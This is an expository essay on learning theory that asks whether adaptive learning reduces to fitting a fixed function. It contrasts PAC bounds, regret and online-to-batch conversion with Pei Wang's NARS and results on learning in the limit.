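# Does Learning Reduce to Fitting a Fixed Function?

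## The two pictures of learning

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs that improve at a task through experience, such as a spam filter that sorts mail more accurately after processing more of it. Most textbooks describe what such a program learns as a function, a rule that pairs each possible input with one output, as the filter pairs each message with "spam" or "not spam". Learning is then a search for a good function, and the search comes to an end. A smaller group of researchers describes learning as adaptation that continues for as long as the system runs, so the same question can get different and often better answers over the years, and no answer is final. The question is whether this open-ended learning still amounts to fitting one fixed function.

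### Function, state and update rule

A function in the mathematical sense gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function, and many algorithms can compute the same one (there are dozens of ways to sort a list of numbers, and they all end in the same sorted list). A learner needs a further ingredient, because something inside it has to change. That ingredient is its state: everything in the system that experience can alter and that affects later behaviour, such as the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), the contents of a memory, or the priorities of the tasks in a queue. Two equations then describe a learner:

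output = f(input, state)

next state = g(state, experience)

The first equation gives the system's answer to an input, based on its current state. The second is the update rule, which turns the current state and a new experience into the next state. "Experience" includes inputs and feedback, and in some systems also the by-products of the system's own work on a problem. The system's history is its full sequence of inputs and outputs. When the state is fixed at its value at a given moment, f depends only on the input, and this is the learned function at that moment. If the state is permanently frozen at that value, the result is a snapshot.

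A program that estimates the chance that a coin lands heads shows why g matters. Its state is two counts, tosses and heads. The function f divides heads by tosses, and g updates the counts after each toss. After three heads in four tosses, the answer is 0.75. If the fifth toss is a tail, the answer to the same question becomes 0.6. The estimate keeps changing, but by less and less, because the nth toss can shift it by at most 1/n. If the coin's bias stays constant (that is, if the data source is stationary), the estimate converges to that bias.

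If the program instead counts only the last twenty tosses, each new toss replaces the oldest, and the estimate changes by 0.05 whenever the two differ. This change is as large on the thousandth toss as on the twenty-first. With a fair coin, the two tosses differ about half the time, so the estimate never settles, even though the coin stays the same. The function f still divides heads by tosses, but the update rule is different.

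### Train, freeze, use

In the standard picture, g runs during training and then stops. The state changes as examples come in. The designers then freeze it and use the resulting snapshot.

Mitchell (1997), in lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*, sets out the recipe with a program that learns checkers. The task is playing checkers, the measure of performance is the percentage of games won in the world tournament, and the experience is games against itself. The designer must then decide what the program should learn, and the candidates are both functions. ChooseMove takes a board position and returns a move, while V takes a board position and returns a number. The textbook calls it "useful" to reduce the problem of improving at a task to the problem of learning some particular target function, so the reduction is a convenience for the designer. The recipe does not prove that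 all improvement has this form or require g to stop when the tournament begins.

In *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (2021), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University and a persistent critic of the standard picture, gives a short history of how the convenience turned into something like a definition. Researchers tied intelligence to problem solving, which computer science had already formalized as following an algorithm, so learning became the improvement of an algorithm. A learning algorithm takes in training data and produces a "model", which is itself an algorithm for the practical problem. In supervised learning, where the data are pairs of inputs and correct outputs, this amounts to approximating a function from samples of it. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, it amounts to optimizing a function. Both have a training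 phase and a working phase, and a system that should learn while it works needs special arrangements. Wang also supports his criticism by noting that the field has had to coin separate terms, such as online learning, lifelong learning and transfer learning, for features that human learning combines. This is fairly weak evidence, because researchers could equally have coined these terms while extending the standard picture with some success.

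The older literature assumed less about learning. *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), in the *Encyclopedia of Computer Science and Technology*, counts as a learning system any system that uses information from one interaction with its environment to do better in future interactions. According to the article, some of these systems interact and improve continuously, while others sharply separate training from later performance. It treats convergence on a stable set of rules as a concern of one research tradition, pattern recognition, rather than as part of the definition of learning. It also excludes classifiers with fixed rules from the class of learning systems, so by its usage a snapshot is something a learner has produced and is no longer a learner itself.

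### Adaptation without a last answer

Wang states the alternative most formally in *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* (2011). He describes a system's experience as a sequence of percepts and its behaviour as a sequence of actions. A problem S is a stretch of the experience, and its solution R is a stretch of the behaviour. Computer scientists normally write R = F(S), and Wang objects that this relation does not depend on experience, because the same S brings the same R whenever it occurs in the system's life. In an adaptive system, a later occurrence of S may bring a different response, and "usually" a better one. The qualifier is needed because a system that keeps changing can also get worse, and the definition does not rule that out. R = F(S) is the first of the two equations above with the state left out.

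Wang and Li's conference paper *Different Conceptions of Learning* (2016) states the question most directly, contrasting function approximation with self-organization. A function-approximating learner approximates an input-output function from given instances, while a self-organizing learner rearranges aspects of itself according to experience. In the slides for the paper, Wang and Li claim that the input-output relation of a self-organizing system "is not, and does not converge to, a fixed mapping", and they accept that this makes the system less predictable.

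Their example is NARS, a reasoning program that Wang designed to work with too little knowledge and too little time. It has no separate phases for learning and working. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, an online book, Wang denies that learning is an "improving routine" in addition to the system's "working routine"; he says it is just the long-term effect of the reasoning. Each question the system works on changes its memory, which it then uses for the next question.

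In the ordinary way of using a computer, as Wang describes it in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, the machine waits for a problem, runs the matching algorithm, reports the output, and then resets its working environment. The reset is a large part of why the same question gets the same answer next time. A chess program may go through an enormous number of internal changes while it calculates a move. If it erases them all afterwards, and the calculation involves nothing random, it will play the same move in the same position a year later under the same conditions. Internal change therefore distinguishes the two pictures only if it lasts from one problem to the next.

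Researchers within mainstream reinforcement learning have made a similar complaint. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists as its second dogma the implicit focus on agents that find a solution and then stop learning, such as an agent that stops once it has learned to play a game optimally. The paper proposes treating learning as adaptation and focusing on continual improvement instead of an optimal endpoint. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023) formally defines the continual problem as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. This definition covers some problems and allows for others in which stopping does no harm.

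Wang is also more moderate here than his vocabulary suggests. In *Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (2009), he prefers a ready-made algorithm when there is enough knowledge to find one and enough time to run it. He presents his own approach as a supplement for other situations.

### Which "same problem"?

The dispute is over whether a learner may give different answers to the same problem, since everyone agrees that its answers may vary from one problem to another. Wang uses a sorting example to distinguish three meanings of "the same problem."

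"Sort any sequence of comparable items" is a problem class, and its solution is a method, such as quicksort. "Sort 3, 2, 4, 1" is an instance of that class, and its solution is the list 1, 2, 3, 4. An occurrence is one occasion on which somebody gives that instance to a particular system. If the system gets it on Monday and again on Thursday, after doing other things in between, those are two occurrences. In conventional computing, a programmer solves the class once, and the machine applies the method to instances. The description doesn't need to include occurrences, because Monday's run and Thursday's run are interchangeable.

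One obvious objection is that Wang has only made the classes smaller. Perhaps the system has no method for sorting in general but does have one for 3, 2, 4, 1, which would make that instance a class with one member. Wang answers that a system like his may handle even two occurrences of that instance differently. The objector could then say that each occurrence has its own algorithm. Wang grants that people could talk this way, but such an "algorithm" exists only as a record after the event. Nobody can rerun it on the next occurrence, so the word no longer helps to analyse the system. He adds that the next run is unpredictable *unless* one specifies everything in the system and its environment, a qualification that becomes important later.

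The sorting example separates the three levels cleanly, but the list has only one correct order. A system may find that order faster on Thursday than on Monday, or fix an answer that was half right, but it cannot improve on a correct answer. A case with incomplete evidence works better for showing how an answer can change when the earlier one was not a mistake.

Suppose a doctor gets the same written case in three successive years: a man of fifty-eight, a former smoker, who has had a dry cough for two months and takes a tablet for high blood pressure. In the first year she suggests an inhaler, because most of the similar patients she has treated turned out to have mild asthma. By the second year she has had several patients whose cough cleared up when they stopped taking that type of tablet, so she advises changing the tablet first. By the third she has met two patients in whom the tablet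 was only part of the explanation, so she changes it and also orders a chest X-ray. Her first answer was reasonable given her experience at the time, and it would be odd to call it a malfunction. The class and instance are the same each year, and only the occurrence differs. If we treat her experience as the state, the two equations describe all three years, with f getting the same input each time and a different state.

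A defender of the standard picture has two replies. One is that the doctor is approaching the right answer and will stop changing her mind when she reaches it. The other is that her answer was always a function, provided that the patients she has seen count as part of the input. Only the first reply implies that she will settle on an answer, since the second would be true even if she changed her mind every year until she retired.

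### Three claims that people run together

"Learning is fitting a function" can therefore mean at least three things. Later sections test each of them.

1. At each moment, a learner computes some function from inputs to outputs (the momentary claim).
2. In the course of learning, a learner settles on one such function (the settling claim).
3. One fixed function describes the learner's whole life, if it takes the entire history as its input (the whole-life claim).

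The momentary claim nearly follows from the first equation, because fixing the state leaves a function of the input. If a system makes random choices, the function returns probabilities of outputs instead of a single output. If answering a question alters the state, asking one question after another can't reveal the whole function, since the second question is put to a different state. Copying the state and putting each question to a fresh copy solves this problem. Wang accepts in his online book that saving and copying his system's memory at a given moment is technically easy, so even a system built to have no fixed mapping has snapshots.

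The settling claim is the one Wang and Li deny, and neither equation determines whether it is true. The two coin programs have the same f and get the same tosses, but only one settles. Whether a learner settles depends on its update rule and the data it receives, so the question needs proof or experiment for each system. Whether a learner *should* settle is a separate question. Learning theory, the mathematical study of when learners succeed, has its firmest results for stationary data sources, where settling is usually desirable.

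The whole-life claim is the easiest to accept and to misuse. Either coin program, started from empty counts and given the same sequence of tosses, always ends with the same estimate. The restless program is therefore as much a fixed function of its history as the one that settles. Wang accepts something very close to this, writing that the design of his system is, conceptually, a function from the system's experience to the state of its memory. That function is g, applied repeatedly from the initial state. He also agrees that his program runs on an ordinary computer and that every step it takes follows an algorithm, so pointing this out does not refute him. But the whole-life claim does not prove the settling claim, so it is a mistake to argue that "it is all a computable function in the end, so learning must be a search for one". A function can still describe a system that never settles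 on a mapping from questions to answers. Wang's use of "non-algorithmic" for such problem solving can suggest otherwise to a reader who misses that he applies the term only at the level of whole problems.

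## What the function-fitting account proves

Whether a learner settles on one function depends on its update rule and its data, so the case for the function-fitting account rests on theorems about particular kinds of learner and data. The best-known theorems give how many training examples are enough for someone to stop updating a learner, use it as it is and expect few mistakes. Others extract a single function from a learner that never stops changing.

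### Loss, risk and the number of examples

Suppose the spam filter has a list of twenty suspicious words. Each possible rule uses a subset of the list and counts a message as spam if it contains at least one word in that subset. Each word is either included or not, so there are 2^20 possible rules, a little over a million. Learning theorists call each candidate function a hypothesis and write H for the whole class.

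A loss is a number that measures how bad one output is. For the filter it is 1 for a misclassified message and 0 for a correct one. The true risk of a hypothesis is its expected loss on a new message from the source. Nobody can compute this without knowing the source's probabilities, so the learner has to work with the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the m examples it has:

true risk of h = expected value of loss(h(x), y)

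empirical risk of h = (1/m) × sum of loss(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the m examples

Empirical risk minimization means choosing the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk. It works only if a rule that did well on old messages also does well on new ones, and it may not. With a million rules and only ten messages, many bad rules can get all ten right by luck.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, worked out conditions under which a program learned from examples can be relied on. He calls a class of programs learnable if some algorithm can, in a feasible number of steps and with high probability, produce a program from the class that is almost always right. This is usually called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. "Approximately" refers to ε, the true risk that the user will tolerate, and "probably" refers to δ, the tolerated chance that an unlucky sample leads to a program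 with a higher risk than that. The examples may follow any probability distribution, "determined arbitrarily by nature" in Valiant's phrase, as long as it stays the same.

The version that textbooks usually give is for a finite class H that contains the target, meaning a rule that makes no errors. The following number of examples is then enough, where |H| is the number of hypotheses:

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

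The proof starts with one bad hypothesis, meaning one whose true risk is above ε. It gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it gets m independent examples all right with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that at least one of them gets all m examples right is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

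For the filter, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound is 20 × (13.86 + 3.00) = 337.2, so 338 labelled messages are enough. With a probability of at least 95%, every rule that makes no mistakes on those messages will misclassify at most 5% of future ones. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules, so squaring that number, to about a trillion, raises the requirement only to 615. Without the assumption that the class contains a perfect rule, the learner can aim only for an error rate within ε of the best rule's, and a similar argument based on Hoeffding's inequality (a limit on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value) gives about 14,000 messages.

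Valiant uses an urn to explain why the source's probabilities don't matter. The urn holds a huge number of marbles of S types in unknown proportions. He proves that 2h(S + ln h) random draws are enough for the types still unseen to make up less than 1/h of the urn, with a probability above 1 − 1/h. With ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. Any types missing from the sample are very probably rare, so they will seldom come up in later draws. The reasoning works only if those draws come from the same urn.

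The bound also does not account for the computation needed to find a good rule. With a thousand suspicious words there are 2^1000 rules. The bound rises to a manageable 13,923 messages, but no computer could try every rule. This class has a shortcut, which is to cross off every word that occurs in a legitimate message and keep the rest. Valiant suspected that many classes have no such shortcut. He argued that if secure ciphers exist, then some fixed functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn in feasible time.

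In the proof, independence justifies multiplying the probabilities for single examples, and a stationary source justifies giving every example the same chance of exposing a bad rule. The guarantee about future messages also requires that they come from the same source as the training messages. But spammers reword their messages once filters start to catch them, and *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) lists spam detection first among the tasks whose source drifts.

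### Judging a learner that never stops

A PAC bound evaluates one function, whereas online learning theory evaluates a learner over its whole run. At each step t, the learner predicts with its current function h_t, sees the right answer, incurs a loss and updates its state. In a 2026 foreword to Orabona's *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi, who wrote an earlier book on the subject, points out that there is "no single predictor" to evaluate, only an algorithm that produces a sequence of predictions. The data need not come from a random source, and an adversary may choose them. Cesa-Bianchi does not treat online learning as a rival to the statistical theory. He thinks researchers pick the one whose tools suit their problem.

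Without a source there is no true risk, so the theory uses regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparison strategy. The usual comparison is the best fixed function, chosen after all the data is known.

regret after T steps = total loss of h₁, h₂, …, h_T − smallest total loss of any one h in H

The two coin programs from the previous section have very different regrets. Each program's estimate is its guess about the next toss, and its loss is the squared difference between the guess and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails). With a fair coin, the best fixed guess is close to 0.5 and loses about 0.25 per toss. The program that counts every toss has an expected regret of about 2.7 after 10,000 tosses, because its extra loss per toss shrinks toward zero. The program that counts only the last twenty keeps losing an extra 0.0125 per toss, so its regret reaches about 126.

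This definition uses the fixed function only as a benchmark. A learner can have low regret even if its functions h_t never converge to the best fixed function or to any other. Its regret can even be negative, when its changing functions outperform every fixed one. Theorists can also compare the learner with a strategy that changes over time, which matters when the source drifts.

### From a sequence to one function

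A regret bound for a changing learner can nevertheless yield a guarantee for a fixed function. The technique is called online-to-batch conversion, and Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, gave it a particularly simple analysis, with tools from a theory that assumes nothing about the source. Run an online learner once through T independent examples from a stationary source, keep every function it uses along the way, and average their outputs. If the loss is convex (explained below), the average is a single fixed function with this property:

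expected true risk of the average ≤ true risk of the best h in H + regret/T

*Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) states the result in this form, where "regret" means an upper bound on the learner's regret. If that bound is √T, it is 100 after T = 10,000 examples, and the averaged function has an expected excess risk of at most 100/10,000, or 0.01.

1. The function h_t depends only on the examples before step t, so example t is new to it. Its expected loss on that example therefore equals its true risk.
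2. The learner's average loss over the run is then, in expectation, the average true risk of all the functions it used.
3. By the definition of regret, that average loss exceeds the average loss of the best fixed function by regret/T.
4. With a convex loss, the loss of an averaged output is at most the average of the separate losses (Jensen's inequality). If two functions output 0.4 and 0.8 and the outcome is 1, their squared losses are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The averaged output, 0.6, has a loss of only 0.16.

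Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues credit Helmbold and Warmuth with the version for expected risk, and prove one that holds with high probability. For losses between 0 and 1 and 10,000 examples, the true risk of the averaged function is, with 95% probability, at most about 0.025 above the average loss the learner incurred. This bound is convenient in practice because the learner can add up its losses as it goes.

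Averaging does not work for every task. If 60% of a filter's successive rules classify a message as spam, their average output is 0.6, which is neither "spam" nor "not spam". When the loss is not convex, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues instead select one function from the run. Each function predates some of the examples, so those later examples can serve as its test set. The method adds a penalty to the test error of functions with few examples left to test them, then keeps the function with the lowest total. *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) also describes a cruder method, picking one of the functions at random.

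When the source is stationary, the examples are independent and the regret is low, an adaptive sequence does reduce to a function, because somebody can build a fixed function that predicts about as well as the changing learner did. The twenty-toss program illustrates this well because its changes are pure noise. Its guesses never stop scattering around 0.5, but the average of 10,000 of them is so close to 0.5 that its expected excess risk is below 0.0001, well under the 0.0126 limit that the conversion guaranteed. Freezing the average loses nothing of value, and the average predicts better than any typical snapshot of the program.

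The learner may never have used the averaged function, though, and the theorem does not imply that the learner settles. *Anytime Online-to-Batch Conversions, Optimism, and Acceleration* (2019) partly addresses this with a learner that uses the running average as its answer at each step. With equal weights, the answer at step t can move by at most 1/t of the range of possible answers, much like the estimate of the program that counts every toss.

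### The step that fails when the source changes

Regret bounds of this kind hold for any sequence of data, and Jensen's inequality holds for any convex loss, so neither depends on the source of the data. But when that source changes, a function's loss on the next example is no longer tied to its risk in later use.

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time for 5,000 tosses and 10% of the time from then on. The program that counts the last twenty tosses adjusts soon after the change, and its average loss over 10,000 tosses is about 0.095. The average of all its guesses is about 0.5. If the conversion still worked, this averaged guess would have an expected risk of at most 0.095 on the next toss. The actual risk is 0.25, because the average includes guesses from the first half, which suited those tosses but not toss 10,001.

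Mohri and Muñoz Medina bound the risk on the next example when the source changes. They define the discrepancy between two sources as the largest difference in true risk between them for any hypothesis in H. For the two phases of the coin it is 0.8, because a constant guess of 0 has a risk of 0.9 in one phase and 0.1 in the other. Their bound adds the average discrepancy between the past sources and the next one to the usual terms, which shrink as data accumulate. The added term doesn't shrink with more data and will probably grow, because the oldest examples tend to be the most out of date. In the coin example, half of the tosses come from the wrong phase, so this term is 0.4.

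One remedy in Mohri and Muñoz Medina is to minimize empirical risk on only the most recent examples. If the discrepancy between one step's source and the next is at most Δ, the best number of examples to keep is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), and the resulting bound on excess risk is roughly proportional to Δ^(1/3). If drift is eight times slower, a learner should keep four times as many examples, and the bound falls by about half, but it stays above zero as long as the drift continues. They also adapt online-to-batch conversion to drift by replacing the plain average with one weighted to minimize their bound. The output is still a fixed function, but it is meant for the next example, and continued drift will make it obsolete too.

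The independence of the examples is a separate assumption, and theorists can relax it while keeping the general strategy. *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) applies the same conversion to examples that depend on one another.

### Settling without knowing it

Another line of theory concerns whether a learner ever arrives at exactly the right answer. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* contrasts this with PAC learning, since there is no ε, no δ and no bound on the number of examples, only the question of whether the learner converges. In E. Mark Gold's classic 1967 model, a learner receives the strings of an unknown language one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and guesses the language after each. It succeeds "in the limit" if, after some finite time, its guesses are all the same and all correct. A class of languages is learnable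 in this sense if a single algorithm succeeds on every language in it.

Finite languages are easy to learn by guessing that the language consists of exactly the strings seen so far. Once every string has appeared, this guess is correct and stays correct. But the learner cannot determine when it has reached this point, because a new string could always appear.

If one infinite language is added to the class of all finite languages, no learner can identify every language in the class. Take the language of all strings made of the letter a, and suppose some learner can identify every finite language. A teacher repeats "a" until the learner guesses the language that contains only "a", as it eventually must. The teacher then repeats "aa" until the learner guesses the language of those two strings, moves on to "aaa", and continues in this way. Over time the teacher presents the whole infinite language,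 and the learner changes its guess infinitely often. The class of possible targets and the way the examples arrive together prevent the learner from settling on a guess. A better update rule would not help, because the argument applies to every learner that can identify all the finite languages.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already studied the logic of such guessing in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965). An earlier paper by Gold, on "limiting recursion", appears directly before Putnam's in the same issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. An ordinary decision procedure answers "yes" or "no" and stops. Putnam lets the procedure change its answer any finite number of times and doesn't require it to signal when it has finished, but its last answer must be correct. Somebody who always believes the latest answer will make finitely many mistakes,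 though even at the end "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

Wang retells an example from Peter Kugel's 1986 work. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do for every program. Kugel's procedure prints "no" immediately and then simulates the program step by step. If the simulated program stops, the procedure prints "yes". Its last answer is always right. It changes its answer at most once, which puts the problem in Putnam's separate category for questions with a fixed upper limit on the number of changes. Even when the limit is known, only a "yes" is certain, because a program that is still running might stop after another hour or another century.

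Putnam also proved that trial and error can answer exactly the questions an ordinary algorithm could decide if it could look up whether any given program stops. That is far more than an ordinary algorithm can decide on its own, but trial and error gives no way to know when an answer is final.

Kugel's procedure is also a problem for the recipe of training a learner, freezing it and then using it. If we run the procedure on all programs in parallel and freeze it after n steps, the snapshot will wrongly answer "no" for every program that stops after step n. A larger n corrects some of these answers, but every snapshot is an ordinary algorithm, so by Turing's theorem no snapshot is right about every program. The learner therefore never computes its target, even though the target is a definite, fixed function and the learner eventually settles on the right answer for each program.

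### Right answers from a changing description

Gold's criterion requires the learner to eventually settle on a single program, even though many different programs can compute the same function. John Case and Carl Smith studied a weaker criterion, behaviourally correct learning. From some point on, every program the learner guesses must compute the right function, but it may guess a different program each time.

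A learner can have a good reason to keep changing its program even after its guesses are correct. Suppose it has to identify a function from its values on 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the first value encodes a program that is right about all but finitely many inputs. On some of the exceptions, the program runs forever. The learner can guess a patched program that looks up the values seen so far in a table and uses the original program for everything else. Once the table covers all the exceptions, every later guess computes the function exactly. But the table still grows with each new value, so the program it guesses never stops changing.

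Tabulating only the values that the original program gets wrong does not solve the problem, because the learner has to run the program to check a value, and it cannot distinguish a slow answer from one that will never come. Kugel's "no" raised the same difficulty. *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* places the criteria in a strict order, from learners that make a single final guess, through learners that settle on one description, to behaviourally correct ones. The order is strict in that each step adds classes of functions that were not learnable before, so some classes are learnable only by a learner whose descriptions can keep changing.

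In terms of the two equations, such a learner's state, its stored program, never stops changing, but the function that determines its answers eventually becomes fixed. Wang and Li make a stronger claim about self-organizing systems, which is that even the input-output relation does not settle.

### Which results depend on settling

These results differ both in what has to stay fixed and in where the requirement comes from.

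| Result | What the guarantee covers | Must the learner settle? |
|---|---|---|
| PAC bound | One snapshot after m examples | No, but the source must be stationary |
| Regret bound | Total loss over a run | No |
| Online-to-batch conversion | A fixed function built from the run | No, but the source must be stationary |
| Gold's learning in the limit | Exact identification of the target | Yes, its description must |
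| Putnam's trial-and-error procedures | The last answer to each question | Yes, separately for each question |
| Behaviourally correct learning | The function computed | Its function must, its description need not |

The PAC bound covers every rule that fits the examples. After the 338th message, the filter could switch to a different rule every day, and the same guarantee would hold for all of them as long as each still fitted those 338 messages. This explains the bound's entry, which may be surprising because the theorem is the one most closely associated with training and then freezing.

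If the filter keeps learning from the same source, it will eventually settle. With probability 1, every rule with a true risk above zero will eventually make a mistake and drop out. Because the class is finite, this process ends, and the surviving rules can disagree only about messages that have zero probability of arriving. The filter settles because the class is finite and contains a perfect rule, and because the source is stationary, but the proof of the PAC bound doesn't assume that it settles.

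Only the theories of exact identification require a learner to settle outright, because settling is part of how they define success. The PAC bound is therefore poor evidence that learners in general settle, and Wang's objection that some never do does not refute it. His objection is stronger against the assumption of a stationary source, on which both the PAC bound and the conversion depend.

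## A system that answers the same question differently over time

Wang and Li's claim that some learners never settle describes an existing program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), so it can be checked against how the program works. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a technical report on NARS version 2.2 from 1993 and a second edition of its formal logic from 2025. An axiom is a statement that a reasoning system never revises. NARS has no axioms among its beliefs about the world, so even a fact that the user typed in can lose support.

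Wang designed the system for "insufficient knowledge and resources", by which he means three restrictions. Its memory and processing capacity are fixed. New tasks can arrive at any moment, all under some time pressure. Users may enter anything that the system's formal language, Narsese, can express, including statements that contradict earlier ones. The system therefore can't wait for 338 labelled examples before giving its first answer.

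### Two numbers for every belief

NARS stores what it knows as statements, each with a truth value made up of two numbers:

frequency = positive evidence / total evidence

confidence = total evidence / (total evidence + 1)

After four presses of a red button, three of which started a pump, the statement "if someone presses the red button, the pump starts" has a frequency of 3/4, or 0.75, and a confidence of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. The added 1 stands for one further piece of evidence. Confidence is therefore the amount of evidence so far divided by the amount the system will have after its next observation, so it can approach 1 but never reach it.

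In the next six presses, the pump starts only once. The system combines old and new evidence by adding the counts, a rule set out in Hammer's *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (2022). Positive evidence is now 3 + 1 = 4 and total evidence is 4 + 6 = 10. The frequency drops to 0.40 and the confidence rises to 10/11, or 0.91. A user who asked about the pump before and after those six presses would get different answers.

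Confidence also determines how far a single observation can move the frequency. If the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the two formulas give:

new frequency = old frequency + (1 − old confidence) × (outcome − old frequency)

After four presses, the next press moves the frequency a fifth of the way towards 1 or 0. After ten, the next press moves it only an eleventh of the way. The coin program that counts every toss uses the same update rule. If the pump has a constant chance of starting and the system counts every press, the frequency will converge on that chance. The truth values on their own would therefore settle, so whatever prevents NARS from settling must be in the parts that determine which evidence contributes to an answer.

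Many answers depend on inference as well as direct counts. In *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning*, Wang gives the system three statements: birds are animals, robins are birds, and Tweety is a robin. Each has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, which corresponds to nine pieces of evidence, all positive. When all the evidence is positive, deduction multiplies the confidences, so the conclusion that Tweety is an animal has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73. Other kinds of inference give weaker conclusions. If the system is also told that Tweety is yellow, it can generalize that robins are yellow, but with a confidence of only 0.45. Different combinations of beliefs can therefore give different answers to the same question, and NARS never has time to try them all.

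### The working cycle

Memory consists of concepts. A concept holds all the beliefs and tasks that share a term, so "robins are birds" belongs under both "robin" and "bird". A task is a piece of new knowledge to absorb, a question to answer or a goal to achieve. Every concept, task and belief has a priority, which is a number between 0 and 1. NARS repeats the following cycle until somebody stops it:

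1. Move new tasks from a buffer into the concepts they belong to.
2. Choose a concept, then choose one task and one belief from it. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its priority.
3. Apply the inference rules that fit this task and this belief.
4. Adjust the priorities of the concept, task and belief according to the quality of the result, and return all three to memory.
5. Put the results in the buffer as new tasks. If one of them is the best answer so far to a user's question, report it.

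Suppose the user asks whether pressing the button will start the pump. An early cycle may pair the question with the belief formed from the first four presses, and NARS then reports 0.75 with a confidence of 0.80. A conventional program would stop there, but NARS records the answer as its best so far and keeps the question active at a lower priority, while raising the priority of the belief that supplied the answer. A later cycle might pair the question with a belief that the pump needs an intact fuse, which produces a new question about the fuse.

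The fuse question then competes with other tasks for time, and it may still be active after the system has dropped the pump question. This would be wasteful if the system existed only to answer its user. Wang's defense is that NARS is meant to adapt to its environment, and an answer about the fuse may help with similar questions later.

No cycle marks a question as finished. Instead, the system deletes the items with the lowest priority when memory is full, and a question can be deleted this way before it has received any answer.

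### How priority and durability divide the time

Priority sets the speed at which the system works on a task. A task with a priority of 0.8 gets, on average, twice as many cycles as one with 0.4. If priorities never fell, old tasks would hold their share forever and new ones would have to squeeze in beside them. Each priority therefore has a durability d, also between 0 and 1, which controls how fast it decays. A priority of u falls to u × d after one unit of time, to u × d² after two, and so on. Adding up the priority over all future time gives the task's expected share of processing:

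relative time = −u / ln d

For a task with a priority of 1, doubling the durability from 0.4 to 0.8 roughly quadruples the time, from 1.09 to 4.48.

A user can distinguish an urgent task from one that deserves long attention with two numbers, priority and durability. Suppose one task has a priority of 1 and a durability of 0.4, and another has a priority of 0.25 and a durability of 0.8. Added up over time, their priorities come to almost the same total, 1.09 and 1.12. But the first task at first gets four times as much time as the second. After two units of time both priorities have fallen to 0.16, and after four units the second task gets four times as much time as the first.

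The formula gives only relative amounts. A task gets every cycle if it is the only one in the system, whatever its priority, but can get almost none if there are many others. The formula also assumes that durability stays constant, whereas NARS re-evaluates both priority and durability each time it works on the task.

### What has changed by the second asking

By the time the user repeats the pump question on Thursday, the six new presses have changed the system's state, but it would have changed even without them. Monday's work left behind new beliefs, such as whatever the system concluded about the fuse, and raised the priority of the beliefs that had proved useful. Wang notes that when someone repeats a question that took a long time to answer, the answer usually comes sooner. How the system handles a question thus depends on what people have asked it as well as on what they have told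 it.

The answer also depends on the system's other tasks. If NARS is busy on Thursday, the question will get a few cycles and a shallow answer. If it is idle, the question will get many cycles and perhaps a better answer. On an ordinary computer, running several programs at once slows each one without changing its output. In NARS, the tasks share one memory, so they also affect which beliefs the system consults for a question, in what order, and how far it gets.

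The system's answers change from Monday to Thursday because its memory changes. Wang rejects the idea that the random selection in the second step of the cycle explains the difference. Random selection is just a convenient way to divide time unevenly, and the answers would still change if a programmer replaced it with a deterministic procedure.

Wang contrasts NARS with an older design, the rule-based system, which has a permanent store of rules and a temporary working memory. The rules may combine in ways that nobody wrote down in advance, but the system clears its working memory after each problem. He therefore considers it conventional, however complex its reasoning.

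### Solving cases instead of classes

In the conventional approach, a person finds a method for solving a class of problems, and the machine applies it to each instance. Wang calls this algorithmic problem solving and counts most machine learning as part of it. Reinforcement learning, for example, replaces the human designer but still aims to produce a method for the whole class.

Case-by-case problem solving merges the two steps. The system works directly on the current occurrence of the problem, and the sequence of operations forms as it proceeds. Each operation follows an algorithm, but these algorithms handle tasks such as choosing beliefs, drawing conclusions and dividing up time, and none is specific to pumps.

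A system may lack a usable algorithm for a problem because none can exist, nobody has found one, the system doesn't know it, or running it would take too long. Even then, the system may be able to solve some instances by using their particular features, just as a person can notice that a pump has a blown fuse without knowing a general theory of pumps.

The method changes what counts as a solution. In the algorithmic view, an output is either correct or incorrect. NARS may produce no solution, one solution or, in Wang's words, "a sequence of solutions, each of which is better than the previous ones". It may also do well on one instance of a problem and fail on a very similar one, because it has no general method for that class of problems.

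The usual theory of how computing time grows with problem size doesn't apply at this level either, because there is no fixed procedure whose steps one could count. Wang offers the weaker assurance that a hard question won't paralyse the system. The question's priority declines, the system carries on with other tasks, and knowledge it gains later may still supply the answer.

### Does the relation really fail to converge?

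Wang and Li argue from this mechanism that the input-output relation is not a fixed mapping and does not converge to one. Function approximation generalizes from samples on the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs. In NARS, many small algorithms interact through a shared memory that every task changes. Wang and Li deny that these interactions amount to one overall algorithm for handling a task.

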